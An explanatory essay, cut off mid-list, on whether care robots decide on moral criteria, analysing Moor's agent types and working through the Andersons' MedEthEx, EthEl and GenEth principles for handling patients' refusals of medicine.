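# Whether robots that care for the sick, the elderly and children decide on moral criteria

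## What is claimed of care robots, and the terms needed to judge it

A care robot is a machine, with or without a humanlike body, that monitors, assists or reminds a person who depends on care, or keeps them company. Engineers have built or proposed such machines for old people living at home, hospital patients and children. Some researchers hold that a care robot can choose what to do on moral grounds. Others reply that it only carries out or imitates the moral judgement of its makers. This debate belongs to the field of machine ethics.

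In a typical case, an old woman of sound mind lives alone with a robot that looks after her medicines. One evening it brings her a pill and she refuses it. The robot can remind her again, wait, or call a nurse. Reminding her repeatedly treats her like a child. Waiting may let her come to harm if the pill matters more than she thinks. Calling the nurse may keep her safe, but it reports her to someone else for a decision that was hers to make. A human carer would face a minor moral question here, and the dispute is about whether the robot faces one too.

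### The claim

In *Machine Ethics in Care*, the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn (2024) describes what she calls an explicit moral agent, a system that has a representation of the options open to it and "is able to choose among them based on moral criteria". Moral criteria are considerations that count morally for or against an action, such as harm, benefit and respect for a person's wishes. Her model is a chess program, which keeps a record of where the pieces stand, works out which moves the rules allow, and picks the one most likely to lead to a win. The care robot she has in mind would do roughly the same in someone's living room, but would pick the action that best meets the moral criteria.

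The usual argument for giving care robots a capacity for moral decisions starts from the shortage of carers and the wish of many old people to stay in their own homes. A robot helps with either only if no human has to supervise it all day. When it is alone with an old person, it will encounter refusals, falls and long silences, and something has to determine how it responds. Misselhorn concludes that it needs some capacity for moral decisions. But if a nurse were on call to handle every refusal remotely, most of that need would disappear, along with much of the saving in staff.

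One objection is that the programmers make the decisions. Misselhorn replies that the designers of chess programs and of AlphaGo, which beat professional players at the board game Go, could not have prescribed each move, because they play far worse than their programs. She calls such systems agents in their own right partly because nobody can fully foresee or control their behaviour.

This reply shows only that no programmer chose the particular move. The standard for a good move may still have come entirely from the programmers. That doesn't matter in chess, where the rules define winning, but no rulebook defines the right response to a refused pill. The pill case is also much simpler than Go. Wendell Wallach, a Yale bioethics scholar and one of the founders of the field, has used the same example to make the opposite point. According to Yale Scientific, a student magazine, he held that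 the designers of a robot caregiver can foresee that a patient will refuse her medicine and can program the response directly. He therefore considered it a case of "operational morality", in which all the moral significance lies with the humans who design and use the machine.

Predictability is probably the wrong test of whether a robot decides on moral criteria. A program that chooses by consulting a short table of harms and wishes may be perfectly predictable, and a program that nobody can predict may contain no moral criteria at all.

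Misselhorn claims only that her machines are functional moral agents, meaning that they process moral information and act on the result. She ascribes no consciousness, free will or responsibility to them. The machines follow their norms and cannot question them. She compares them to a chatbot that prints "apples are healthy" without ever having come across an apple. People can take the sentence to mean something because they already talk about apples. Similarly, they can count a machine's output as moral because they already have a moral practice to fit it into.

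### What care robots do at present

The advertised robot butler existed only as a prototype when Misselhorn wrote. The robots that caregivers encounter or expect to encounter have narrower jobs. Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, asked 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about four kinds: robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs, and assist with walking and moving about. The caregivers mostly liked the idea, more so for carrying and heavy work than for close interaction with people. They also worried about dependability and about keeping a human in charge.

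That is a survey of opinion about robots, so it doesn't measure how much a robot on a ward decides unaided. Judging by the job descriptions, that depends on the task. Fetching linen involves hardly any moral choice, but a robot that helps people into bed will eventually meet someone who does not want to go. The caregivers who asked for human oversight would presumably want the robot to call one of them at that point. If so, they would not allow the unsupervised operation on which the argument for moral machines depends.

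### Four readings of the claim

To say that a machine chooses on moral criteria can mean at least four things, and people on both sides slide between them.

1. The behaviour reading: what the machine does matches what morality asks. Nothing follows about how it came to do it.
2. The design reading: its designers' values constrain it. Somebody thought about harm or respect and built a limit into the machine.
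3. The representation reading: the machine represents moral considerations and chooses by them. Somewhere in the program a number or a statement stands for the harm, or for the woman's wish, and the choice depends on it.
4. The understanding reading: the machine understands those considerations and accepts them as reasons. It grasps what harm is to the one who suffers it, and acts because of that.

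In a variation of the woman's case, the pill is a vitamin. Missing one dose has almost no effect, so the right thing is to leave her in peace. Four different carers, on four different evenings, each do so.

The first is a reminder device with a broken loudspeaker. The second is a working device that must stay quiet for an hour after any refusal, because its designer disliked the idea of nagging. The third is a robot that stores one number for the harm of a missed dose and another for the weight of a refusal, compares them, and stays where it is as a result. The fourth is a human nurse, who waits because she sees that the decision belongs to the woman. All four pass on the behaviour reading. On the understanding reading, the nurse passes and the first two devices clearly fail. The robot also fails, unless comparing two numbers amounts to understanding what they stand for.

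If the pill is instead a heart drug that she cannot safely miss, the broken device is still silent, and the device with the one-hour rule still waits an hour unless its designer anticipated heart drugs. The comparing robot calls for help because the doctor has entered a larger figure for harm, which changes the result of its comparison. The nurse goes back in and argues. Changing the facts of the case therefore reveals the broken loudspeaker and distinguishes a fixed rule from a comparison of considerations, but it doesn't distinguish the comparing robot from the nurse. More pill cases won't do so either. To distinguish them, we have to ask what genuine moral reasoning requires.

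Authors differ in which reading they defend. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) set the field the task of getting machines to act "as if they were moral agents" and put off the question whether a machine can be genuinely ethical. Their goal matches the behaviour reading, but they expect to reach it through representation, since they want machines that can assess whether the options before them are ethically acceptable. Misselhorn defends the representation reading and disclaims the understanding reading. A critic who objects that the robot feels nothing for the old woman is therefore denying something Misselhorn never asserted. A better objection would be that representation without understanding does not deserve the word "moral".

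### Moor's kinds of ethical agent

Most of this debate uses terms from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. Moor sorted machines by the sense in which they might be called ethical in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006), and went through the kinds again in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007).

An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's examples are a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduce the demand for boys forced to ride.

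An implicit ethical agent is a machine whose design makes it behave acceptably, though it has no representation of moral considerations. Moor's examples in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* are cash machines, which must pay out the right sum, and cockpit alarms that warn pilots when the ground is near. In care, the plainest example is a reminder device with features its makers added for the patient's sake, such as a drawer that releases only one dose or a tone that stops after a minute. Strictly, a device that only beeps at a fixed time is in the same class as Moor's watch.

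Misselhorn mentions devices that always call the physician after a patient refuses medication three times. Whoever chose that number made a moral judgement about when concern for a patient outweighs her right to be left alone. The device contains only the number, and applies it whether she refuses a vitamin or a heart drug.

Designers can build bad values into a robot as easily as good ones, often without meaning to. Anderson and Anderson, in *Machine Ethics*, describe a demonstration video of a robot that only sets and gives reminders. It asks a woman whether she has taken her medication, has her show it the empty pillbox, and lectures her on how important the medication is. A relative watches over the internet, and there is no hint that the woman knows this. Assuming she is a competent adult, the Andersons find this paternalistic and not respectful enough of her autonomy.

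The next level is the explicit ethical agent, which represents moral considerations and uses them to choose between actions. Moor adds that it must cope with a variety of situations and, when principles conflict, work out a resolution that fits the facts. In 2007 he thought such machines were still futuristic, though Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson soon offered their medication robot as an early example. The level above is the full ethical agent, a being such as a competent adult human that makes moral judgements, can often justify them, and has the features people normally ascribe to one another: consciousness, intentionality (having thoughts that are about something) and free will. Moor advised the field to aim for explicit agents and leave full ones to speculation.

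Implicit, explicit and full agents correspond fairly well to the design, representation and understanding readings. Moor allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree, and the Andersons report a view that a neural network trained to give ethical answers falls in a grey area. Nobody can point to the part of such a network that stands for the patient's wish. Susan Anderson thinks a machine must be able to justify its behaviour by a principle it actually used if people are to accept it as ethical. Moor likewise recommends judging a robot above all by the justifications it can give. That is a sensible test of representation, provided that the robot really used the cited principle to reach its decision. It is a weaker test of understanding, since the comparing robot could print "the harm was small and she had refused" by reading out its own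 figures.

Some philosophers reject Moor's levels altogether. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that only full ethical agents are agents at all. If he is right, an "implicit ethical agent" is not an agent, but this does not affect the four readings, because none of them relies on that word. Czyszczoń (2025) asks how useful Moor's levels still are to regulators now that the European Union has its AI Act.

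Moor also points out that a robot might be quite competent to decide what somebody should have for her next meal, but she would still be justified in wanting to decide for herself. So even if a machine can choose on moral criteria, it doesn't follow that anyone should let it do so.

### According to duty and from duty

Moor says that explicit agents act from ethics and not merely according to it, a contrast that comes from Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges an inexperienced customer the same price as everybody else. If he does so because a reputation for honesty is good for trade, he acts merely in accordance with duty. Kant grants the action moral worth only if the shopkeeper acts from duty, charging that same price because he owes the customer honesty.

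A care robot can fall on the wrong side of this line for two reasons. The device with the one-hour rule leaves the woman in peace without representing her wish. Its maker may also have added the rule because customers return machines that nag, which is the same motive as the shopkeeper's.

Moor writes that a machine acts "from" a principle, which is Kant's wording, but he does not adopt Kant's psychology. Kant's dutiful person has a will, and has inclinations that may conflict with duty. A robot has no inclinations to overcome, which Moor considers an advantage, and he asks why ethical robots could not be more like angels than people are. He also thinks a robot could be ethical without consciousness, just as a chess program plays well without it by getting the information it needs and processing it acceptably. So by "from" he seems to mean that the principle takes part in producing the action,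 which is the representation reading. Readers who take the word in Kant's sense will suppose Moor is promising that the machine understands the principle.

To act for a moral reason is to do something because of what makes it right. If it is enough that a stored figure for harm changes the result of a calculation, a robot that compares such figures acts for a moral reason. If the robot must also have some grasp of what the figure stands for, it does not act for a moral reason, however well it behaves.

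### Duties that can give way

Someone must first specify the moral considerations that a machine is to represent. Many builders of care robots have drawn on the list of prima facie duties that the British philosopher W. D. Ross set out in *The Right and the Good* (1930). A prima facie duty holds unless a stronger duty outweighs it in the case at hand. For example, if a man promises to lend a friend his car and the friend turns up drunk, the duty to keep the promise is real, but the duty to prevent harm outweighs it.

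Ross gave no formula for deciding which duty takes priority when duties conflict. He doubted that there were general rules for this and left it to judgement in each case. A program has no judgement to fall back on, so any machine that works with prima facie duties needs a rule of the kind Ross doubted, or a way of getting one.

*Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress (first published in 1979), organises medical ethics around four principles that provide a ready-made list of duties for care. Respect for autonomy means accepting and supporting the decisions of a person able to make them. Nonmaleficence means causing no harm. Beneficence means preventing or relieving harm and doing good. Justice means sharing out benefits, burdens and costs fairly. Misselhorn shows that nonmaleficence and beneficence are distinct with the example of a surgeon who amputates a leg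 to save a life, which does some harm and a very great good.

When a patient refuses a pill, autonomy is a reason for the robot to wait, while beneficence, and perhaps nonmaleficence, is a reason to remind the patient again or call a nurse. Justice matters if the call takes the nurse away from another patient who needs her more. The care systems that Misselhorn discusses use only the other three principles, presumably because a machine that serves one person does not have to divide its help fairly among several.

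### Three ways of building it

Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial Morality* divided the methods of giving software moral capacities into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, and the field still uses this division.

A top-down design starts from a principle and derives the action. For example, it is wrong to override a competent person's refusal, and a third reminder would override the woman's refusal, so a third reminder is wrong. The difficulty is mostly in the second premise, because the principle doesn't determine whether a third reminder overrides her refusal or only asks her again. A program that counts up good and bad consequences has a similar difficulty, because consequences continue indefinitely and it has to stop counting somewhere.

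Designers who work bottom-up begin with cases. For example, they may train a neural network on many human verdicts about particular situations, and the network extends the pattern to new ones. This approach suits philosophers who doubt that morality consists of principles. Misselhorn thinks a purely bottom-up system is unsuitable for care because nobody can say when it has learned enough, its behaviour is hard to explain, and the patient bears the risk. The system's answers may satisfy the behaviour reading for years without showing whether the representation reading is also true of it.

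A hybrid design fixes a framework of values in advance and lets the system learn how to apply them. Wallach expects that moral machines will eventually need both elements, and Misselhorn proposes a hybrid care system that learns how its user ranks her values. Such a system can adjust how much privacy counts against health for a particular user, but its designers decide beforehand whether privacy is included at all.

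## The robot that decides whether to accept a refusal of medicine

Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, spent several years building machines that decide what to do when a patient refuses treatment. They began with MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers, and reused its principle in EthEl, a program that reminds old people to take their medicine. By 2010 they had EthEl running in a Nao, a humanoid robot about 58 centimetres tall. Misselhorn classes their approach as strongly top-down, since the finished machine applies a fixed principle, but the principle was derived from judged cases, which is a bottom-up method.

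Anderson, Anderson and Armen named an earlier program Jeremy, after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Its user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring to each person, from +2 to −2, and how likely that was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplied the two figures, added up the products for each action and recommended the action with the highest total. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), they explain that they wanted something better because most ethicists reject a theory under which a large enough total can justify killing one person to save several. They kept the scale of −2 to +2 and applied it to duties.

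Ross's theory of prima facie duties suited the Andersons, except that he left conflicts between duties to judgement. They distrust that because, as they point out in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* in Philosophy Now, people are likely to emphasise whichever duty lets them act in their own interest. They wanted an objective rule for resolving conflicts and hoped that a computer could help to find one.

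### A refusal in numbers

UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot* (2010) reports Susan Anderson's view that there is no agreement on which ethical principles to program into machines. Her team chose medical ethics partly because its experts agree more than those in other areas of applied ethics, and then narrowed the field to a single dilemma. When a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended, the worker can accept the decision as final or try again to change the patient's mind.

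Three of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles bear on her choice: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for autonomy. Even a competent patient's decision is fully autonomous only if he adequately understands his condition and what will happen without treatment. The decision must also be sufficiently free of outside pressures, such as relatives or a lack of money, and of inner ones, such as pain, the effects of drugs, irrational fears or values that he will probably give up.

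MedEthEx asks the health worker questions about the patient and converts her answers into a score for each duty under each action.

| Score | Avoiding harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | The action will probably prevent severe harm | It will probably improve the patient's life significantly | It follows a decision that the health worker believes is fully autonomous |
| +1 | It will probably prevent some harm | It will probably improve his life somewhat | It follows a decision that she believes is not fully autonomous |
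| 0 | It will probably neither cause nor prevent harm | Neither action is likely to improve his life | Not used |
| −1 | It will probably lead to some preventable harm | The other action would probably have improved his life somewhat | She tries again to change his mind |
| −2 | It will probably lead to severe preventable harm | The other action would probably have improved his life significantly | Not used |

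*Towards a Principle-Based Healthcare Agent* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) rules out a score of −2 for autonomy, which would mean forcing the treatment on the patient. The scores for both actions make up a case profile. Only 18 profiles are possible, because the harm at stake is none, some or severe, the benefit at stake has the same three levels, and the decision is either fully autonomous or not.

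### From four judged cases to a principle

Anderson and colleagues gave the program four of the 18 cases, each with a verdict based on the views of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and of the team's own ethicist.

In the religious case, a man refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid him to take medicine. The health worker should accept his refusal. She should also accept the refusal in the rumour case, where a patient turns down a drug because of a false rumour that it is unsafe. The drug could only relieve some symptoms of a passing virus, so too little is at stake to justify pressing him.

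She should try again in the cancer case, where the patient refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself against clear evidence that he has no cancer. She should also try again in the surgery case, where a man with a large benign growth on his face refuses a simple and safe operation. Years of rejection have left him resigned to being an outcast, and his doctor believes the refusal comes from depression.

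For each case, the program subtracts the worse action's score on each duty from the better action's score. A positive difference means that the duty favours the action the ethicists judged right.

| Case | Right action | Harm difference | Benefit difference | Autonomy difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Rumour | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
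| Surgery | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

The program then uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that takes true and false examples of a relation and searches for logical rules that cover all the true ones and none of the false ones. Here the relation is "supersedes", which means that one action is ethically preferable to another. The four verdicts are the true examples. Swapping the two actions in each verdict produces four false examples, such as that pressing the religious man supersedes accepting his refusal. The swap also reverses the sign of every difference.

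One of the rules is easy to retrace by hand. The search starts with no restrictions, so every action supersedes every other. A rule that covers the cancer case must admit differences of 2 for harm, 2 for benefit and −2 for autonomy. It must also exclude the false examples, whose differences, in the same order, are (4, 4, −3), (0, 2, −2), (−2, −2, 2) and (0, −4, 2). Requiring a harm difference of at least 1 excludes all of them except (4, 4, −3), which is the religious case with its actions swapped. Requiring an autonomy difference of at least −2 excludes that one too, so the rule places no restriction on benefit.

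The complete principle has four such rules. The bounds below are those that Anderson and colleagues print, and the names are only labels.

| Rule | Harm difference | Benefit difference | Autonomy difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | at least −4 | at least −4 | at least 3 |
| Little at stake | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
| Harm | at least 1 | at least −4 | at least −2 |
| Large benefit | at least −4 | at least 3 | at least −2 |

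An action supersedes the alternative if it meets all three bounds in at least one row. No difference can be lower than −4, so a bound of −4 restricts nothing. Under this rule, a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence.

This principle also gave the accepted answer in the other 14 cases, but 12 of those answers follow from the four verdicts without any machine learning. If the health worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, she should surely accept one when less is at stake, which settles eight cases. Similar reasoning from the rumour case settles one more, and from the cancer case another three.

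Only two cases required the program to generalise beyond its training cases. In both, the patient's decision is not fully autonomous, and harm is at stake but no benefit. The program ranked trying again above accepting the refusal because the Harm rule sets no condition on benefit, and the ethicists agreed. The program generalised correctly, but the evidence for this is two cases, judged by the same consensus that had supplied the training verdicts.

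A simpler program would have given each duty a fixed weight and added up the results. The team thought that weights could not express how the duties relate, and their cases prove them right. Let *h*, *b* and *a* be the positive weights of harm, benefit and autonomy. The cancer verdict requires 2*h* + 2*b* to exceed 2*a*, so *h* + *b* must be greater than *a*. The religious verdict requires 3*a* to exceed 4*h* + 4*b*. But if *h* + *b* is greater than *a*, then 4*h* + 4*b* is greater than 4*a*, and therefore greater than 3*a*, so no weights can produce both verdicts.

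In effect, a fully autonomous refusal rules out further persuasion, whatever else is at stake. This differs from Ross's view that any duty can be outweighed by a stronger one. A defender could say that no competing duty in these 18 cases happens to be strong enough to outweigh the patient's autonomy.

The Andersons believe that nobody had explicitly stated this principle before, and they take it as a sign that machines can help to advance ethics. The principle is probably less new than they think, because it is close to soft paternalism applied to doctors. Philosophers had long discussed this view, which holds that interfering with a person's choice for his own good is acceptable only if the choice is not fully voluntary. The team also sees support for Ross's view that harming is worse than failing to help. But the harm in their cases comes from untreated illness, which the health worker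 fails to prevent but doesn't cause, so the cases provide little evidence about causing harm.

### The antibiotic example

Misselhorn uses a milder version of the religious case. A patient refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, understands the consequences, and risks only moderate complications. Accepting his refusal scores +2 for autonomy, −1 for avoiding harm and −1 for benefit. Pressing him to take it scores −1 for autonomy, +1 for avoiding harm and +1 for benefit.

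If a program simply added up the scores, accepting would get 0 and pressing would get +1, and it would recommend pressing him. The learned principle works with the differences instead. Subtracting the scores for pressing from those for accepting gives:

- autonomy: 2 − (−1) = 3
- harm: −1 − 1 = −2
- benefit: −1 − 1 = −2

The differences of 3, −2 and −2 meet the Full autonomy rule, so accepting supersedes pressing. In the other direction the differences are −3, 2 and 2. An autonomy difference of −3 is below the bound in every row, so pressing does not supersede accepting, and the health worker should accept his refusal.

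If he refuses because of a false rumour about the drug, accepting his refusal scores only +1 for autonomy, and the differences in favour of pressing become −2 for autonomy, 2 for harm and 2 for benefit. These meet the Harm rule, so MedEthEx recommends trying again. The change in the autonomy score reverses the advice, and that score depends on whether the health worker believes that the man's decision is fully his own, which is arguably the hardest moral question in the case. The program's questions can guide her towards an answer, but she has to judge the patient herself.

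*Robot Be Good*, the Andersons' own article in Scientific American, omits the principle's condition that the patient's decision is not fully autonomous. It says a health care robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever not doing so would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. By that wording, the robot should challenge the religious man's refusal, since accepting it would fail to prevent harm.

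Misselhorn writes that caregivers should "override" a patient's decision if doing so slightly violates his autonomy and he would otherwise suffer some harm or miss a great benefit. She also leaves out the condition about full autonomy. The slight violation cannot replace that condition, because trying again counts as a slight violation (−1) in all 18 cases. "Override" is also too strong, since trying again means more persuasion and the team excluded forced treatment from the start. If caregivers followed her wording literally, they would override the patient in her own example.

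The missing condition may be more than careless wording. Misselhorn also reproduces the later principle from GenEth, the Andersons' program for deriving duties and principles in dialogue with an ethicist. That principle has no Full autonomy rule either, and on her figures it also favours pressing the man to take the medicine.

### From adviser to reminder

When a machine only advises, a human still makes the decision. Anderson and colleagues started with an adviser because they expected the public to accept a machine's advice more easily than its actions, and because the user could supply the facts and take over where ethicists disagree. Other researchers have continued to work on advisers. Meier, Hein and colleagues, for example, present an advisory algorithm for a range of moral dilemmas in medical institutions in *METHAD*.

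EthEl acts on its own results. It decides when to remind a patient to take a medicine and, if she refuses, when to notify an overseer, usually a doctor. The Andersons reused the MedEthEx principle, arguing that the same three duties apply and that notifying the overseer corresponds to trying again. The correspondence is doubtful because notifying means reporting the patient to somebody else rather than talking to her, and none of the four training cases involved a report.

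The doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that could result from missing it, and how long that harm would take to arise. She also enters the greatest benefit expected from the medicine and how long it would take to lose that benefit. From these figures EthEl calculates how the scores for reminding rise over time and those for staying silent fall. Once the patient disregards a reminder, the scores for notifying and not notifying change in the same way. EthEl acts when the principle ranks action above inaction.

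The numbers in this example are invented. A heart drug is due at eight in the morning. The doctor enters considerable harm (2), which takes eight hours to develop, and some benefit (1), which takes eight hours to disappear. Assume that both change at a steady rate, that reminding gains whatever silence loses, and that reminding scores −1 for autonomy and silence +1.

After *t* hours, reminding the patient scores *t*/4 for avoiding harm and staying silent scores −*t*/4, a difference of *t*/2. The difference reaches 1 at ten o'clock, which meets the Harm rule, and the robot reminds the patient. If she refuses and the calculation for notifying the doctor starts from zero at that point, the robot emails the doctor at noon. If the full harm took only four hours to arise, the robot would remind her at nine and email the doctor at ten.

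For a vitamin, the doctor might enter no harm from missing it and some benefit from taking it, which would be lost over a day. The benefit difference never exceeds 2, and the Large benefit rule requires 3, so on these assumptions the robot leaves the patient alone. Misselhorn sees this as EthEl's advantage over a device that always calls the physician after three refusals.

The illustration depends on scoring silence at +1 for autonomy, which is the MedEthEx score for going along with a decision that isn't fully autonomous. If silence scored +2, the autonomy difference would be −3, no rule would favour reminding, and the robot would never remind anyone. A score of +1 makes sense for a first reminder, because the patient may have forgotten, but less sense after a considered refusal. None of the inputs that the Andersons list concerns the patient's reasons, so a robot working from those inputs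 alone would eventually report the religious man to his doctor, whereas MedEthEx would advise accepting his decision.

No ethicist chose the harm bound of 1 either. The training cases show only that a difference of 0 is too small and a difference of 2 is enough, and the program used the lowest whole number above 0. Choosing 1 over 2 had no effect in MedEthEx, where the harm differences are always even numbers. In EthEl the harm grows gradually, so the bound determines when the reminder comes. With a bound of 2, which fits the four verdicts equally well, the heart patient would get her first reminder at noon instead of ten.

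### The Nao demonstration

The Andersons then programmed the principle into a Nao, a robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. According to Scientific American, the robot can find a patient who is due a reminder, walk to her, bring her the medicine, talk to her, and email the overseer if necessary. The Andersons wrote that, to their knowledge, it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions.

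The robot chooses only whether to remind the patient, wait, accept the refusal or notify someone. It learns nothing about ethics while it works, because the learning took place during software design and the robot uses only the result. The article also describes a more capable EthEl that would spend its day fetching drinks, carrying messages and looking for nurses, but that robot was still imaginary and would have needed a more complicated principle.

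### The robot's ability to justify itself

The Andersons claim that EthEl is an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, though only minimally and in a narrow domain. They base this mainly on its ability to justify its decisions. EthEl can show a principle about harm, benefit and autonomy and which scores met it, whereas a device that calls the doctor after three refusals can show only that it counted to three.

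The principle the robot cites is also the one that produced its action. If the doctor had entered a lower value for the harm, the robot would have acted later or not at all, and its explanation would have changed to match.

However, the robot's explanation doesn't include the moral reason for accepting a refusal. Anderson and colleagues write that the health worker should accept the religious man's refusal because the decision concerns his body and a patient should have control over what is done to it. The program contains the value +2 in place of that reason. If the patient asked the robot why her autonomy should count for so much, it could only point to the principle and the cases behind it. Many human carers would soon run out of reasons too, but most could say something about what it is like when other people decide for you.

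### Did the programmers decide?

A sceptic could argue that the robot delivers a decision other people have already made, since humans are involved in nearly every step. The Andersons selected the duties and the scale, ethicists judged the cases, and a doctor estimates the harm. The robot only subtracts and compares the result with four rows of numbers.

Misselhorn's reply that the designers of a chess program could not have prescribed its moves is little help here. The ethicists could answer all 18 MedEthEx cases themselves, which is how the team knew that the program had got them right. Anyone with the doctor's figures can work out by hand when EthEl will send its email. Nobody chose only where the bounds fall between the judged cases, which is an accident of the search and involved no moral thought. If the robot had to surprise its makers to count as deciding, it would qualify because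 of the least moral part of the system.

A better reply is to compare the robot with a nurse, who also got her standards from other people. Her parents taught her not to bully, and her instructors taught her that a competent patient may refuse treatment, perhaps using cases much like the Andersons' four. When she accepts a patient's refusal, nobody concludes that her instructors made the decision. If getting its standards from others meant that the robot could not decide on moral criteria, the same would be true of the nurse.

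The sceptic therefore needs a different contrast, and an obvious one is that the nurse can go beyond her training. If the patient says the pills make her so dizzy that she is afraid of falling, the nurse will see that taking the drug may also do harm, even if no instructor ever mentioned it. EthEl takes input from the doctor about the harm of missing a dose, but has no input for the harm of taking one. An ethicist could add a case like this to the robot's training, but the robot cannot detect that the case is missing.

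This is a serious limitation, but it doesn't show that the programmers made the evening's decision. Many people, such as dutiful trainees, apply rules they have never questioned, and we don't usually say that someone else makes their decisions for them. Misselhorn places her functional moral agents at this level of moral reasoning, which she calls "conventional", a term from the moral psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg.

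It is probably fairest to credit the decision partly to the robot and partly to its designers. The programmers and ethicists decided how harm, benefit and autonomy bear on a refusal. The robot applied their standard to this woman's case and chose to email her doctor at noon, a choice they did not make because they knew nothing about her or her heart drug. The Andersons accept a similar division, since *Towards a Principle-Based Healthcare Agent* calls such robots ethical agents but holds their human designers responsible for what they do.

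The Nao robot decides on moral criteria for this one kind of decision if that only means representing the criteria, because stored values for harm, benefit and autonomy determine what it does. It does not if deciding on moral criteria requires understanding them.

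## The eldercare robot that ranks all its actions by duties

The Nao that brought pills and emailed a doctor used its principle only to handle reminders and refusals. The Andersons later worked with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute to build a robot that uses its principle to choose every action, including when to return to its charger. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes the robot in simulation and as a physical machine. It uses seven duties instead of three. The team had fixed the duties and the scale in advance for MedEthEx, but for this robot the project's ethicist worked them out in dialogue with GenEth.

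### How GenEth finds the duties

GenEth, a "general ethical dilemma analyzer", starts with no duties, no scale, and a principle under which all actions are equally good. The ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions and then enters cases. For each case, she gives the right action and the morally relevant features, such as harm. The program infers a duty to minimise or maximise each feature. It then uses inductive logic programming, as MedEthEx did, to search for a principle that fits all the verdicts.

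GenEth uses contradictions to guide its dialogue with the ethicist. If she judges two cases with the same scores differently, either one of her verdicts is wrong or the scores leave something out. When GenEth detects such a contradiction, it prompts her for a new feature or a wider scale.

In *GENETH*, Anderson and Anderson rebuild the reminder dilemma. A patient refuses a medicine, and the machine must choose whether to notify an overseer. They begin with a case where the patient will come to harm without the medicine and notifying is right. This case gives the program a duty to minimise harm, with +1 for notifying and −1 for not notifying.

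In the next case, the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the right action is to stay silent. The relevant feature is benefit, and the right action lacks it, so GenEth infers a duty to *minimise* benefit and prompts the ethicist to confirm it. She refuses, and the program switches to a duty to maximise benefit. The right action then does worse on the only duty in play, which GenEth treats as impossible. The program prompts her for a reason to stay silent, and she enters respect for the patient's autonomy.

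A medicine that would clear up debilitating symptoms then gets the same scores as the comfort medicine but the opposite verdict, so the ethicist lets benefit range from −2 to +2. Finally, a patient who is due for a mildly useful medicine doesn't respond at all, and the overseer should know. The scores again match those of the comfort case, so the ethicist adds interaction as a feature.

Adding duties as cases require them is better than fixing them beforehand, because the ethicist has to justify each one with a case that needs it. But GenEth can detect that something is missing only when someone has given it two conflicting verdicts, and the ethicist then has to work out what it is. A robot working in a flat gets no verdicts, so it can't detect that its list of duties is too short.

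### The notification principle and the antibiotic

Before the ethicist adds interaction, the dialogue produces a principle with three clauses, which also appears in Anderson and Anderson's *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*. As in MedEthEx, an action only has to meet one of the clauses.

| Clause | Harm difference | Benefit difference | Autonomy difference |
|---|---|---|---|
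| Harm | at least 1 | any | any |
| Large benefit | any | at least 3 | any |
| Little at stake | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |

Interaction adds a fourth clause, which is met when the interaction difference is at least 1. It also adds a condition to the last row, which requires an interaction difference of at least −1. The three rows above are the MedEthEx principle without its Full autonomy row, which protected the man who refused an antibiotic on religious grounds.

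On Misselhorn's scores, pressing him is 2 points better on harm and 3 points worse on autonomy than accepting his refusal. The Harm clause requires only a 1-point advantage on harm, so pressing him wins, while accepting his refusal satisfies none of the clauses. The later principle therefore reverses the verdict.

The reversal comes from the range of the scores. In MedEthEx the Harm rule also required an autonomy difference of at least −2. GenEth's ethicist scored autonomy only from −1 to +1, so the difference can never fall below −2 and the condition would exclude nothing. Anderson and Anderson note that the reminder dilemma doesn't need the wider range, and within the narrower one the two principles give the same answers. The antibiotic man's case, with a difference of −3, falls outside that range. Restoring the old condition would stop the principle from favouring pressing, but without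 the Full autonomy row it would rank neither action above the other.

One could rescore the patient within the range, with +1 for respecting his refusal and −1 for going against it, but the Harm clause would still apply and the robot would still notify the overseer. That may not be a mistake, since a doctor who hears of the refusal can still accept it, and a machine that cannot distinguish conviction from confusion perhaps ought to pass the matter on. But then the rule is tolerable only because a competent person takes over after the robot applies it. If someone used the same rule to decide whether to keep pressing the patient, that safeguard would be gone, and the thresholds would not show the problem. A rule learned for one decision does not necessarily fit another just because both involve the same three duties.

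### Choosing among six actions

The eldercare robot can charge its battery, remind the patient to take her medicine and bring it to her, engage her if she has not moved for a while, warn her that it will notify the overseer, notify the overseer, or return to where it waits for tasks. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes how the robot chooses among these actions.

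It begins by reducing its surroundings to ten yes-or-no perceptions:

- the battery is low, or fully charged
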